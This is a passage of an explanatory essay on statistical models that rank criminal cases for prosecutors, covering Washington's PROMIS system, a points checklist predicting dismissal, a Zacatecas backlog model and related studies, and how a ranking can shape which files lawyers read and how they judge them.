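# Statistical models that rank cases for prosecutors: does the advice change decisions when the prosecutor has the last word?

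## What prosecutors decide, and where a ranking enters

A prosecutor is the government lawyer who decides whether a person the police have arrested will face criminal charges. In large offices, cases arrive faster than lawyers can read them closely, and since the 1970s designers have offered prosecutors systems that score each case and sort the files by score. The newer systems use a statistical model, a formula fitted to records of past cases, to estimate how likely each case is to end in a particular way. Lawyers read the files at the top of the list first. The designers promise that prosecutors keep the legal power to make the final decision, but having the list may still change what they decide.

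### From arrest to charge

In *Guiding Prosecutorial Decisions with an Interpretable Statistical Model*, Lin, Chohlas-Wood and Goel describe the process in one large American city, which their data agreement forbids them to name. They used records of about 30,000 arrests between 2012 and 2017 for felonies, the more serious class of crime in American law.

An officer there takes the arrested person to the county jail. The sheriff's staff book the person by registering the arrest under the charges the officer proposes and entering the basic facts in a database, which prosecutors can usually consult within a few hours. The officer then writes one or more reports, including a narrative of the incident. A small group of reviewing attorneys reads this material for about 22 felony cases each weekday and, in each case, either charges the person or dismisses the case. (Dismissal here means that the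 prosecutor brings no charge after an arrest. Judges also dismiss cases at later stages.) Anyone the office charges goes the next day to an arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant faces the charges.

The law limits how long all this may take. The city in the study allows 48 weekday hours, which can be more than 100 hours in total over a holiday weekend. Section 825 of the California Penal Code requires that an arrested person see a magistrate within 48 hours, excluding Sundays and holidays, according to FindLaw's text of the law. The San Diego County Sheriff's Department's jail policy, *Arraignment and Release Under 825 P.C*, also excludes Saturdays and has staff release anyone who has not been arraigned in time. A person can therefore be released because the file was not read soon enough.

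Prosecutors dismissed 47% of the cases that Lin and colleagues analysed. Of the people in those dismissed cases, 96% had spent at least 24 hours in jail before release, and 30% had spent at least 72. Much of the delay arose because reviewing attorneys habitually waited for the police department's final summary packet, which arrived close to the deadline and mostly repeated earlier reports. In 90% of cases, everything else was on file within eight hours of booking. A ranking is meant to make use of the time between when the facts are available and when a lawyer reads them.

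A high dismissal rate does not by itself show that the police arrest the wrong people. An officer can make an arrest with probable cause, roughly a reasonable ground for believing that the person committed a crime. A prosecutor will typically go ahead only if she believes she can prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, the much higher standard used at trial. Many cases meet only the lower standard. This often happens with assault allegations, because there is no physical evidence or no witness.

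*Curbing the Repeat Offender*, a 1977 study by the Institute for Law and Social Research (INSLAW), found that uncooperative witnesses accounted for nearly 40% of the cases in Washington, D.C., that prosecutors refused or that they or the court later dropped. In a sample of 2,997 witnesses, one in four could not be found at the address the police had recorded. Prosecutors may also dismiss a case they could prove because they think prosecution would not serve justice. A model trained on past dismissals therefore reflects what prosecutors did for all these reasons combined, and its output is not an estimate of innocence.

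### One case, with a score, a ranking and a recommendation

Suppose the police arrest a man on a Thursday night after a fight outside a bar, and the jail books him for felony assault. The other man has gone home without giving a statement. A model uses the booking record to give the case a score of 0.78, meaning an estimated 78% chance that prosecutors will dismiss it. On Friday morning the office sorts its waiting cases by score to produce a ranking, and his case comes fourth out of twenty. The office does not issue recommendations, which are explicit statements of what the lawyer should do, such as "release tonight" or "decline to charge".

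The lawyers have time for five extra files that Friday. They read his, agree that the case won't succeed, and ask the sheriff to release him. In the city that Lin and colleagues studied, such decisions reached the sheriff at about four in the afternoon and releases followed at about nine, so he is home on Friday night. If he had ranked ninth, his file would have waited for the summary packet, and he would have left jail at about nine on Monday night, an hour before his 48 weekday hours ran out. The prosecutor dismisses the case either way, but the lower rank would have kept him in jail for three more nights without any lawyer deciding that he should stay.

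In practice, a ranking can be hard to distinguish from a recommendation. A lawyer who knows that the list starts with the cases most likely to be dismissed learns something about a case from its position, even if she never sees its score of 0.78. She may take "fourth out of twenty" as a hint about what to do.

### What final discretion covers, and what it leaves open

Final discretion is the official's legal power to decide a case either way, whatever the model's output. Model designers rely heavily on this power. Lin and colleagues propose their model, a short checklist of points, only for choosing files for early review, in which an arrest file is read soon after booking and well before the charging deadline. They stress that attorneys must still weigh the evidence in each case.

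*Improving Criminal Case Management Through Machine Learning System* (2026) describes a newer system that Sobrino, Hernández and colleagues built with the state prosecutor's office in Zacatecas, Mexico. That office opens about 1,831 cases a month, formally closes 746 and settles another 217 by alternative means, so its backlog grows. Each week the model lists the 300 open cases in the intake unit that are most likely to be finalised within six months, either because nothing more can be done or because another unit takes over. On past data, an average of about 74% of the listed cases were finalised in that time, against about 26% for 300 cases drawn at random. The designers write that prosecutors here also "retain full discretion over whether and how to act on model outputs."

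One sound reason to leave the final decision to a prosecutor is that lawyers know things the database lacks. INSLAW gave the example of a case with an estimated 16% chance of conviction. An office might accept those odds against a defendant with a long record, but not if the evidence came from a plainly illegal search. A prosecutor would usually know about such a search, but the computer's data did not include it.

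A list with no legal force could still change what happens to people, because prosecutors can keep full control of the decision while the steps before it change. A model uses data about the arrest to score the case, and the score sets the case's place in the list. That place affects whether and when a lawyer reads the file. The lawyer who reads it judges how strong the case is, and that judgment leads to a decision and then to an outcome such as a night in jail or a conviction.

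A ranking could change decisions in two ways. It changes which cases lawyers read, and when, as it did for the man in the example. It may also change how a lawyer judges a case once she has opened the file. Psychologists have described automation bias, the habit of giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves, and anchoring, the tendency for a number seen first to influence a later estimate. Either could lead a lawyer to judge a case weak partly because it was near the top of a list of weak cases.

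Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a ranking could affect both which cases prosecutors read and how they judge them. Cases with low scores might never get an early review because capacity runs out, and prosecutors might release the people the model selects too quickly, without examining the facts. An office could reduce the effect on judgment, for instance by hiding the scores and mixing the selected files with others. It cannot remove the effect on reading without giving up the list, because the list is meant to change which cases prosecutors read.

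The Zacatecas model also picks out the 1,000 cases least likely to finish soon. On average, about 319 of these looked old enough for the legal time limit on prosecution to have expired. That figure uses a middle assumption about which version of each offence applies. The strictest and loosest assumptions give about 110 and 652. Sobrino and colleagues present these flags as recommendations to review the file, and warn that staff could mistake them for legal conclusions.

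They also plan a randomised trial. Each week they will take the 600 highest-scoring cases, mark a random 300 for priority review and leave the rest to the normal routine. Their 2026 paper describes the plan but reports no results. The trial will mainly measure how many cases close and how fast, so even a clear gain would need careful interpretation, because a case can close quickly with the wrong decision.

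### An early case: PROMIS in Washington

Prosecutors in Washington, D.C., used a list of this kind half a century ago. The US Attorney there, a federal prosecutor, also handles local crime, and in January 1971 the office began using a computer system called PROMIS (Prosecutor's Management Information System) to help manage about 16,000 criminal allegations a year. INSLAW's *Uniform Case Evaluation and Rating* (1976), a briefing paper from the system's developer, explains how PROMIS scored cases. One score measured the gravity of the crime, with 26 points for each person killed, 7 for each person hospitalized, 4 for each person treated and released, and 5 for a firearm. Another measured the defendant's history, with 10 points for an arrest in the past five years, 5 for more than one previous arrest, 5 for more than one arrest for crimes against the person, and 2.5 for using an alias.

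The weights came from scales that criminologists had devised, so PROMIS scored a case's importance and did not predict its outcome. For misdemeanours, the less serious crimes, the computer sorted each trial day's cases by the defendant's score and used the crime score only to break ties. A petty thief with several arrests would rank above a first-time defendant whose victim had needed treatment.

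In that office, the purpose of the ranking was to choose which cases lawyers would read before trial. Before PROMIS, one attorney recalled in INSLAW's *Special Litigation (Major Violators) Unit* (1976), a lawyer looked at a misdemeanour on the day it came in and "nobody looked at the case again until the day of the trial." The office was losing over 40% of its cases through misplaced files and repeated postponements. With PROMIS, the chief of a special team of six to eight lawyers used a ranked list, printed five days before trial, to pick out the most serious cases. The team then interviewed the witnesses, arranged for them to appear and checked the paperwork.

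INSLAW reported a conviction rate 25% higher for the cases that got this treatment. The figure deserves caution because it comes from the developer and compares cases that differed in kind as well as in preparation. INSLAW's later study of Washington felonies found that repeat offenders' cases were easier to win to begin with. According to a set of endnotes that one research index credits, perhaps wrongly, to Whitaker, the office used the computer's selection only as a back-up to selection by hand for much of the first two years, and eventually dropped the computer's selection.

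INSLAW, the developer, had already responded to the objection that such a list takes away discretion. It argued that "the precise opposite is true", because a lawyer who can see how cases differ has more information to use in exercising discretion. The screening lawyer could also tick a box to send a case to the top of the list, whatever its score.

Felonies offer a partial comparison. Senior prosecutors said that office policy was to put extra effort into repeat offenders, but when INSLAW analysed the felonies of 1973 and 1974, it found that the defendant's record had virtually no separate influence on the effort a case received. Effort was about ten times more sensitive to the strength of the evidence than to the seriousness of the crime. Charles Work, who had run the division for most of 1973, wrote in the foreword that policy guidelines "were not enough" without some tool for carrying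 them out. These findings do not test the ranked calendar, which covered misdemeanours, but they suggest that telling lawyers what to prioritise may do little when nothing in their daily routine brings those cases to their attention.

*Prosecution Management Information Systems* (Brounstein, Firestone and colleagues, 1980), an evaluation for the US Justice Department, reported that 37 jurisdictions were running some version of PROMIS by 1980. Most prosecutors with any kind of computer system used it for scheduling and tracking cases. The evaluators concluded that independent assessments were still needed.

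### Why most of the evidence comes from judges

Judges have received statistical advice on a much larger scale than prosecutors. American courts widely use risk assessments when deciding whom to release before trial. These estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. In 2019 Lin and colleagues called the use of algorithms in charging "quite limited". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk assessments in pretrial release, sentencing and parole, most of it American. They note that these tools are practical to study because a missed court date or a new offence gives researchers a fairly clear benchmark. Charging has no equivalent, because when a prosecutor dismisses a case, nobody finds out whether a jury would have convicted.

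Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also separate three questions that people in the debate tend to treat as one: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than an unaided judge, and what happens to decisions when a judge receives its output. A good result on one does not imply a good result on the others. For example, an accurate tool has little effect on decisions if judges routinely disregard it.

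Findings about judges apply only partly to prosecutors. A judge at a bail hearing has to rule on the person in front of her, with or without a score, whereas reviewing attorneys choose which file to open next, at least in their spare hours. Studies of judges can therefore show how a score affects the judgment of a case, but they show little about how a ranked list affects which files attorneys read.

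Prosecutors also work further from public view, and they often decline a case without publicly giving a reason. In Washington, assistant prosecutors did record their reasons, in a system their superiors could search. Neumann's 1978 law review article, *The New Era of Administrative Regularization*, reports that the office wrote much of its policy into a screening manual and a set of guidelines for first offenders, but disclosed neither their contents nor their existence.

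An assistant prosecutor exercises power that the head of the office has delegated and can supervise case by case, whereas a trial judge answers mainly to appellate courts. PROMIS ratings also served this supervision. Neumann describes them as a basis for detailed oversight of each assistant's discretion, and INSLAW advertised the ability to compare the reasons that subordinates recorded with the scores of their cases. An assistant in such an office has full legal power to depart from the ranking, but a supervisor can see when she does. That might make prosecutors follow a ranking more closely than judges follow a score, though it might make no difference in an office where supervisors never look.

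## How a checklist that predicts dismissal is built

In a 2019 paper, Lin, Chohlas-Wood and Goel introduced the idea of sorting new arrests by how likely prosecutors are to dismiss them. Unlike the designers of PROMIS, they based their weights on what prosecutors in one office had done with earlier cases, and rounded the weights so that a clerk could add them up on paper. Those prosecutors had no such model to consult, so their records provide the baseline for judging whether the advice changes decisions.

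### The cases

The office's records covered 33,944 felony cases. Lin and colleagues removed cases that involved probation violations or warrants from other jurisdictions, and all murders and rapes, because the office reviews those separately. They also removed anyone who was under 18 when the records began, because they could not build a full criminal history for that person. This left 26,606 cases. They then set aside the cases from 2012, so that everyone arrested later had a year of history on file, and the cases from 2017, so that they could see who was arrested again within a year.

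The remaining 18,712 cases date from 2013 to 2016. The researchers fitted their models to the 10,218 cases from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on the 8,494 from 2015 and 2016. Testing on later years is sensible because an office would also use a model on cases newer than those used to fit it. But this test can't show how well the models would perform if policy changed after 2016.

The records also needed corrections. In 54% of cases, the database dated the charging decision after the legal deadline. The researchers followed about 100 cases in real time and found that lawyers had nearly always decided shortly before the deadline, so they moved all the late dates back to the deadline. The database also listed only 0.3% of arrestees as Hispanic, although about 15% of local residents are Hispanic. The researchers reclassified people by surname, which raised the share to 16%, so any result about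 Hispanic arrestees depends on guessing ethnicity from surnames.

### From past decisions to whole-number weights

For comparison, Lin and colleagues first built two complex models that used everything on file within eight hours of booking. The inputs included the time and place of the arrest, the arrestee's age and arrests in the past year, the full list of charges, any weapon, and the length of the police narrative. They also searched the narrative for signs of video footage, a body-worn camera or witness interviews, and converted its wording into 50 numbers. One model was a penalised logistic regression, explained below, and the other used gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees, each fitted to reduce the errors of those before it.

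The checklist follows a three-step method that Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) called select-regress-and-round in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*. Goel was an author of both papers.

1. **Select a few factors.** Lin and colleagues combined an automatic procedure, which adds or drops factors according to how much they help, with advice from people who knew the work. They settled on nine: the number of charges; the numbers of assault, theft, drug and domestic violence charges; felony cases filed against the person in the past 12 months; a gun or knife; an elderly victim; and a gang connection.

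2. **Fit a penalised logistic regression.** A logistic regression gives each factor a coefficient, adds up the coefficients that apply to a case along with a constant, and converts the total into a probability. The penalty grows with the combined size of the coefficients, so the fit keeps them small and sets the weakest to exactly zero. Lin and colleagues also required every coefficient except the constant to be zero or negative, because they reasoned that each factor on the list should make dismissal less likely.

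3. **Rescale and round.** They divided each coefficient by the size of the largest, multiplied by a chosen whole number M, and rounded:

wⱼ = round( M × βⱼ / max |βᵢ| )

Here βⱼ is the fitted coefficient for factor j and wⱼ is its weight on the checklist. If M is 5 and the regression produces coefficients of −1.6, −0.7, −0.3 and −0.1, the weights are −5, −2, −1 and 0, so the last factor drops off the checklist.

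The checklist that resulted has these points:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Initial points | 4 |
| Each felony case filed in the last 12 months | −1 |
| Gang-related | −1 |
| Elderly victim | −1 |
| Each assault-related charge (not domestic violence) | −1 |
| Each drug-related charge | −1 |
| Each theft-related charge | −2 |
| Exactly 2 charges in the incident | −2 |
| 3 or more charges in the incident | −4 |

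A higher total means dismissal is more likely. The four initial points are arbitrary, since adding the same number to every case leaves the order unchanged. Lin and colleagues suggest that an office could tell its lawyers to prioritise cases with a positive total, and raise or lower the initial points to control how many cases qualify. A lawyer who sees "+1" on one file and "−1" on another might think the sign means more than whether a case passes an adjustable cutoff.

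The table does not quite match the formula. The factor with the largest coefficient, ignoring sign, should get a weight of exactly M or −M, because the fraction is then 1 or −1. For example, in the bail checklist that Jung and colleagues built with M set to 10, a defendant who has missed four or more court dates gets 10 points. Lin and colleagues report setting M to 5, but the largest weight in their table is −4. Both released versions of their paper have the same setting and table, and neither explains the difference. They may have used 4, or left a row out of the table. If they used 4, redoing the rounding with 5 would change the −4 to −5 and might change some of the −1s to −2s. That would reorder some cases with similar totals without changing the general pattern.

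Two of the nine candidate factors, domestic violence charges and a gun or knife, have no row. The penalty, the ban on positive coefficients or the rounding could each have removed them. The ban is a plausible cause for domestic violence, because it would have set the coefficient of any factor that made dismissal more likely to zero. Lin and colleagues remark that officers probably already know that prosecutors often dismiss these cases.

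### Scoring cases by hand

For example, a man might be booked on a single domestic violence charge, with no felony case filed against him in the past year, no gang connection and no elderly victim. No row of the table applies to him, so he keeps all 4 initial points, the highest possible total. Prosecutors in the data dismissed just under 80% of cases with that score.

Someone booked on two theft charges with an elderly victim would score 4 − 4 − 2 − 1 = −3. Each theft charge subtracts 2 points, having exactly two charges subtracts another 2, and the victim's age subtracts 1. An office using the checklist would read the domestic violence file well before the theft file. This order reflects only how often prosecutors dismissed similar cases, and many people would consider the domestic violence case more serious.

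The man arrested after the bar fight in the earlier example would score 3 if assault were his only charge. If the officer had also booked him for vandalism, he would have exactly two charges and score 1. The arresting officer proposes the charges, so he or she can move someone down the list by adding a charge before any prosecutor has considered whether it would stand up.

Lin and colleagues raise a related worry that officers who learn how the checklist works might concentrate on the arrests prosecutors are most likely to pursue, and pay less attention to domestic violence. They also give reasons why this might not happen: officers probably know the dismissal rates already, early review would still leave people in jail for at least a day, and the law requires the police to investigate certain allegations. These points are reasonable, but they concern which arrests officers make and don't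 rule out extra charges.

### How accurate the points are

Lin and colleagues measured accuracy with AUC, which here is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen dismissed case above a randomly chosen charged one. Guessing would score 50% and a perfect model 100%. On the test cases, the checklist scored 75%, the penalised regression with all the inputs 82%, and the boosted trees 83%.

The loss is slightly larger than usual for this recipe. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, tested it on 21 public datasets, for tasks such as telling malignant cells from benign ones. Checklists with at most five factors and weights between −3 and 3 averaged an AUC of 87%. Random forests, another method that combines many decision trees, averaged 92% using all the factors.

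The 2017 paper by Jung and colleagues includes a theorem that helps explain why such crude weights do so well. Suppose that a detailed model's scores follow a bell curve for dismissed cases and another, equally wide, for charged cases. Suppose also that simplifying the model amounts to adding random noise to each score. Then

AUC of the checklist = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC of the detailed model) / √(1 + γ) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation, and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the detailed scores within either group. Putting in the figures for the dismissal models, a fall from 82% to 75% corresponds to a γ of about 0.84. On these assumptions, the checklist could add noise nearly as large as the real variation among dismissed cases and lose only seven points of AUC.

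But the errors in a checklist like this are systematic, because it leaves out whether the police have video and whether anyone interviewed a witness. Two men who each face a single domestic violence charge would both score 4, even if a camera recorded one assault and nobody will give a statement about the other. A lawyer who relies on the score will miss this difference, which is obvious from reading both files.

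The difference in AUC may matter little when the task is only to pick about five files a day. Lin and colleagues project that all three models would cut jail time by similar amounts, about 35% for the checklist, though the projection depends on what lawyers do with the list.

### Race, gender and equal scores

A model is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same outcome rate regardless of group. Lin and colleagues checked this by fitting a separate curve of dismissal rates against scores for each group. The curves for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white arrestees were close together. At a score of 4, the dismissal rate was just under 80% in all four groups.

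This is a useful check, but it cannot show that the past decisions were fair. If officers tended to add weak charges when they arrested Black people, those charges would lower the person's score, so a Black arrestee would on average have a weaker case against him than a white arrestee with the same score. Even-handed prosecutors would then dismiss more of the Black arrestees' cases at each score. If they dismissed both groups' cases at the same rate instead, they would be treating Black arrestees more harshly, and the checklist would still look perfectly calibrated. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened in the city.

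The checklist is not calibrated by gender. At a score of 2, prosecutors dismissed about 65% of men's cases and about 73% of women's. A woman with a score of −1 had about the same chance of dismissal as a man with a score of 1. Ranking everyone by the same points would put some women behind men whose cases were less likely to be dismissed, and those women could spend longer in jail.

Lin and colleagues offer two explanations. Prosecutors may have been harsher on men, or more lenient towards women, when the facts were the same. Or the facts may have differed in ways the checklist leaves out, for example if women tended to be accused of less severe assaults. If prosecutors were biased, an office could keep a single table for everyone to avoid carrying the bias forward. If the facts differed, it could add two points for women or build separate models. Some people object to treating the genders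 differently, although Wisconsin already uses gender-specific risk tools in sentencing.

The data are not enough to settle the matter. The researchers suggest reading the files of men and women with the same score and comparing the facts. They write that an office would have to resolve the problem before using any such tool.

### What the model is trying to predict

The model's target, meaning the outcome it is trained to predict, is whether this office dismissed the case. Lin and colleagues count a prediction as correct when it matches what the prosecutor did, even if the prosecutor was wrong. Suppose an office habitually drops domestic violence cases when the victim won't testify, even though camera footage would be enough to convict in some of them. A model that learns this habit from the office's records will rank those cases among the most likely to be dismissed, and it will appear accurate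 even where dismissal was a mistake.

This also complicates any later check on the model. If lawyers began to dismiss cases partly because of their place on the list, more of the highly ranked cases would end in dismissal. The model would then look more accurate because it had influenced the decisions it was predicting.

Newer and far more capable models have the same limitation when researchers give them the same target. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (2026) tests whether large language models can predict prosecutors' decisions in China from a description of the suspect, the procedure and the facts. It measures agreement with the prosecutors using macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each type of decision equal weight, however common it is. GPT-5.4 scored 0.76 with a plain prompt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.86 with a prompt that included one worked example. The cases come from prosecutors'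 decisions in a commercial legal database, so the facts were probably in the prosecutor's own words, written after the decision. That would make the task easier than predicting from a booking record.

Designers can choose a different target, as those in Zacatecas did. In *Algorithms as Prosecutors*, Amaranto, Ash and colleagues (2017) used records from the New Orleans district attorney's office for 1988 to 1999 to predict whether a person would be rearrested within five years after prosecutors dropped the charges. They treated a decision to drop charges as wrong if the person was rearrested. For anyone who accepts that test, a correct prediction in New Orleans is some evidence of whether the prosecutor chose well.

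The two models could lead a prosecutor to opposite decisions about the same person. A 19-year-old man arrested for the first time, on one domestic violence charge, scores 4 on Lin and colleagues' checklist, so his file goes to the top of the list for possible early release. In the New Orleans model, age was the most important factor, and being young and male was associated with a higher predicted risk. The same man might therefore get a high risk score, which would count as a reason to charge him.

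Amaranto and colleagues trained boosted trees on 80,217 people, minus those arrested too late for a five-year follow-up. The model correctly predicted whether someone would be rearrested for about 76% of people in a separate validation set, where about 52% were rearrested. The researchers then compared the model with the office's screeners, the lawyers who decide whether to charge. They divided the screeners into a lenient group and a strict group by how often they charged people. They simulated charging the riskiest of the people whom lenient screeners had let go, until the lenient group's charging rate matched the strict group's. The resulting rearrest rate was 5% to 9% lower than the strict group's.

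There are several reasons to be cautious about that result. The team tried hundreds of model variations, chose the one that performed best on the validation set, and reported results from that same set, which tends to overstate a model's performance. They had not yet used the test set they had held back. The size of the gain is also unclear. *Algorithms as Prosecutors*, a later conference abstract by Chen, Ash and colleagues (2018), gives it as five to nine percentage points, but with a rearrest rate around 52%, a 5% to 9% reduction would be only about three to five points. The comparison is also valid only if both groups of screeners handled similar cases. The abstract relies on random assignment of prosecutors, but according to the 2017 paper, the office may have divided cases by type of crime.

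A deeper problem with judging charging decisions by rearrest is that prosecutors need evidence to charge someone, and some of the "risky" people whom the screeners released may have gone free because nobody could prove the case. Amaranto and colleagues acknowledge that screeners may have been predicting whether they could win, but argue that the comparison still matters because any prosecutor's office would care about rearrests. An office probably would care, but it couldn't properly act on that concern by filing charges it expected to lose. Rearrest also depends on where and how the police patrol, not just on what people do.

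The model also learned only from people whose charges prosecutors had dropped, so it provides no evidence about what charging them would have achieved. A prosecution might prevent later crimes, or it might make them more likely, for instance if the person loses a job because of it.

A project in Norfolk, Virginia, aims to estimate this missing effect. WVTF's *Norfolk prosecutors partner with Harvard to test new AI tool* (2026) reports that Harvard researchers will spend 24 months developing and testing "triage scores" with the city's prosecutors. The scores are meant to estimate whether offering a plea deal raises a person's risk of reoffending, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. This is closer to what a prosecutor needs to know, but it is harder to estimate because nobody can observe the same defendant both with and without the offer. The researchers have yet to publish results. Ramin Fatehi,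 who heads the Norfolk office, told the station that no outside body will oversee how his lawyers use the scores and that "my office and I are the safeguards ourselves."

### No sign of adoption

There is no public report that any prosecutor's office has adopted the checklist. The nearest thing is a plan described in Axios' *A program to mask suspects' race for better charging decisions* (2019). Goel's team at Stanford had two projects for the San Francisco district attorney, one of which was a program to flag the cases most likely to be discharged, based on the office's own history. The team was still developing it and expected to have it ready later that year. Goel said regular audits would check whether it recommended discharge disproportionately for some groups. No report of a launch followed, and Axios does not connect the program with the unnamed city in the paper.

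The other project did go ahead. Courthouse News' *San Francisco DA Turns to AI to Tame Racial Bias* covers the unveiling of software that removes names, neighbourhoods, hair colour and other clues to race from police reports. Prosecutors make a preliminary decision based on the edited report and a final one after seeing the rest of the material. The Yolo County District Attorney's Office, also in California, added a race-redaction tool from the same lab to its charging process. This software changes what a lawyer reads about a case but does not predict how the case will end.

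Prosecutors elsewhere use AI for other work. In KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence* (2026), District Attorney Sim Gill describes tools that make body-camera footage searchable and help with legal research. He says his office does not use AI to make substantive legal decisions for its lawyers.

Lin and colleagues foresaw that offices might not want their checklist. A prosecutor's office does not bear the cost of the nights people spend in jail before a charging decision, and some prosecutors may believe those nights serve a purpose even when they later dismiss the case.

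## How the order of a list decides which cases are read

A low rank can affect a person even if the prosecutor judges every file she reads exactly as she would have without a model. How much it affects them depends on whether the office must eventually read the file. When someone is in jail awaiting a charging decision, a legal deadline forces the office to read the file, so a low rank means a longer wait. A backlog of open investigations may have no such deadline. An office that takes files in order of arrival will eventually reach each one, but if it re-sorts the backlog by score every week, new files can keep overtaking an old one, and nobody may ever read it.

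Offices also differ in how strictly they follow the order. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, interviewed 27 people who built or managed statistical models for public bodies in five countries. One worked for a police department that ranked victims by vulnerability. Its ethics committee had advised staff to work down the list in order, but to let professional judgment override the model. Another, who ran a project that predicted where crime would occur, let officers choose among the top few places. Following the order strictly applies the same rule to everyone, but a tiny difference in score can make one person wait behind another. These are the interviewees' own accounts, and nobody checked what the officers did.

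There is even less evidence about prosecutors. The studies of prosecutors' lists below use old records to work out which cases or people a list would have picked, and do not include observations of lawyers using one.

### Early review of new arrests

Lin and colleagues proposed a plan for their unnamed city that begins with an eight-hour wait after booking. This gives the police time to file their reports and the arrested person time to cool off, which is often an unwritten condition of release. Each morning, a clerk or a computer takes the files that have passed the eight-hour mark and sorts them by their totals on the points checklist. The reviewing attorneys first finish the work due that day, such as cases whose police summary packets have arrived. If they have time left, they open the sorted files, starting at the top.

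An attorney who expects the office to dismiss a case asks the sheriff to release the person that evening. When the summary packet arrives, usually a day or two later, she reads the case again and makes the final charging decision. If the new material persuades her to bring charges, a court can issue a warrant and the police have to arrest the person a second time.

The researchers estimate, from discussions with the office, that it could handle 5 to 10 extra cases a day, weekends included. It has this slack because it staffs for sudden surges, and attorneys on call for a surge cannot easily take on work that needs long uninterrupted stretches, such as litigation. At five early reviews a day, the office would give an early reading to 35 of the roughly 112 felony cases it reviews each week, or about a third, and the rest would wait as they do now. A full charging review takes one to two hours.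 If early reviews took as long, five a day would take 5 to 10 hours of attorneys' time, and during a surge even the top-ranked case might have to wait.

Sorting cases by the chance of dismissal can put a file that would save less jail time above one that would save more. Suppose an attorney has time for one more file on a Saturday morning. One man, booked late on Thursday night, has a 78% chance of dismissal, and another, booked late on Friday night, has a 60% chance. Weekend hours do not count towards the deadline, so without early review the first man would go home on Monday evening and the second on Tuesday evening. If the attorney releases anyone whose case the office would later dismiss, reading the first file saves an expected 0.78 × 48 = 37 hours in jail and reading the second saves 0.60 × 72 = 43, yet the ranking puts the first file on top. An office that cared mainly about jail time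 could instead multiply each person's chance of dismissal by the hours in jail that early review could save, and sort by the result.

### What the 35% projection assumes

Lin and colleagues project that five early reviews a day would cut by 35% the time spent in jail by people whom the office never charges. The key assumption is that whenever an attorney does an early review of a case that the office would eventually dismiss, she has the person released that evening. In support, the researchers note that most of the information is on file by then and that their models predict the final decision fairly well from it. But an attorney has to answer for each release, even if the models are right on average. These attorneys were used to waiting for the summary packet, and some would probably want to see it before letting someone go.

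If the attorneys released only 60% of these people early, the cut would be 0.6 × 35% = 21%. This assumes that they still read five files a day, and that releasing the people they keep in jail would have saved as many hours on average as releasing the others. The cut would be smaller if they were more cautious on Fridays, when an early release often saves a whole weekend.

The projection also assumes that attorneys read every case above a fixed score, so they average five a day but read more on busy days. A team that stopped at five would miss some of those cases on busy days, when it would also have the least time to spare.

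The researchers left people whom the office ends up charging out of the 35%, because the police might have to find and arrest them again, and because many would later be convicted and get credit for the time they had already served. This is a reasonable way to measure the benefit. But even among cases with the checklist's highest score, prosecutors charged slightly more than one in five. An attorney who trusted the list too much would release some of these people, and the projection does not subtract the trouble of arresting them again or any harm they did in the meantime.

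Of the people who spent one night in jail, 33% were arrested again within a year, compared with 30% of those who spent two or more. The two groups may have differed to begin with, so the researchers used the details of the case and the person's record to estimate each person's chance of spending exactly one night. They then paired each person held longer with someone who had a similar chance but spent only one night. In the matched groups, the rates were 33% and 32%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2 to 4 percentage points, so a small increase in rearrests remains possible.

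Matching can balance only what the database records, and an attorney might know something it leaves out, such as a long record in another state. Lin and colleagues therefore calculated what would happen if some hidden factor doubled or tripled both the odds of spending just one night in jail and the odds of rearrest. With about five early reviews a day, the overall rearrest rate still changed by at most a few percentage points. This is fairly reassuring about shorter detention in general, but it is weaker evidence about the people a list would free, because attorneys chose the one-night releases in the data without a list.

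### Three hundred files a week in Zacatecas

A low rank could matter more in Zacatecas, where most open files have no 48-hour deadline. Sobrino, Hernández and colleagues (2026) report in *Designing AI for Prosecutorial Governance* that the state prosecutor's database held over 234,000 investigations in August 2024, of which roughly 55,000 were still open from previous years. The model lists 300 files a week for the intake unit, which receives complaints and either resolves them or passes them on.

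The researchers compared several ways of choosing the 300 files to list. For each week of the test, they trained the models only on information the office had by then and checked which files left the unit within six months. Precision at 300 is the share of listed files that left within that time.

| Method | Precision at 300 | Files out of 300, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.735 | 220 |
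| Extra trees, a close relative | 0.691 | 207 |
| Logistic regression | 0.618 | 185 |
| Single decision tree | 0.573 | 172 |
| Random choice | 0.258 | 77 |
| Past closure rate for the type of crime | 0.253 | 76 |

A single decision tree is a series of questions about a file, and a person can follow the answers down to the result. A random forest averages a large number of such trees, so nobody can work out by hand why a file came 40th and not 400th. But the forest finds about 35 more files per list than the logistic regression and nearly 50 more than the single tree. Choosing a readable model therefore sacrifices more here than in the jail plan, where the complex models had about the same projected saving as the checklist. The comparison did not include a short checklist, so it is unclear how many fewer files one would find. A rule based on the type of crime alone did no better than picking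 files at random.

The forest relies mainly on what the office has recently done with a file. Its strongest predictor is the number of "initiated" events in the past year. The database records one of these when a file moves from one unit to another. The time since the last event also matters, while the type of crime and whether the police had arrested a suspect matter less. The inputs also include the assigned lawyer's caseload and record of closing cases, so two similar files could rank differently because they are assigned to different lawyers. Staff sometimes enter updates in batches, up to a week late, so a file can look idle in the meantime.

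This makes the high precision less impressive than it seems. About 220 of the 300 files that the forest picked did finish within six months, but the test data predate the lists, so those files finished without a list's help. Moving them to the top could make them finish sooner, but only the other 80 could add to the number finished within six months. A random 300 would include about 223 files that were not going to finish in time. Many of those may be hopeless, but some may need only a phone call. To get the most from its lawyers' time, the office would want to know which files would turn out differently if a lawyer read them, and no model trained on these records estimates that. The randomised trial that Sobrino and colleagues plan should at least show whether priority review closes more of the high-scoring files.

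The model was much weaker in the unit for cases without an identified suspect. Few such cases finish within six months, and the models there were only modestly better than the ranking by type of crime. A lawyer there who worked down a list of 300 cases would be following an order that contained little information.

### Files at the bottom

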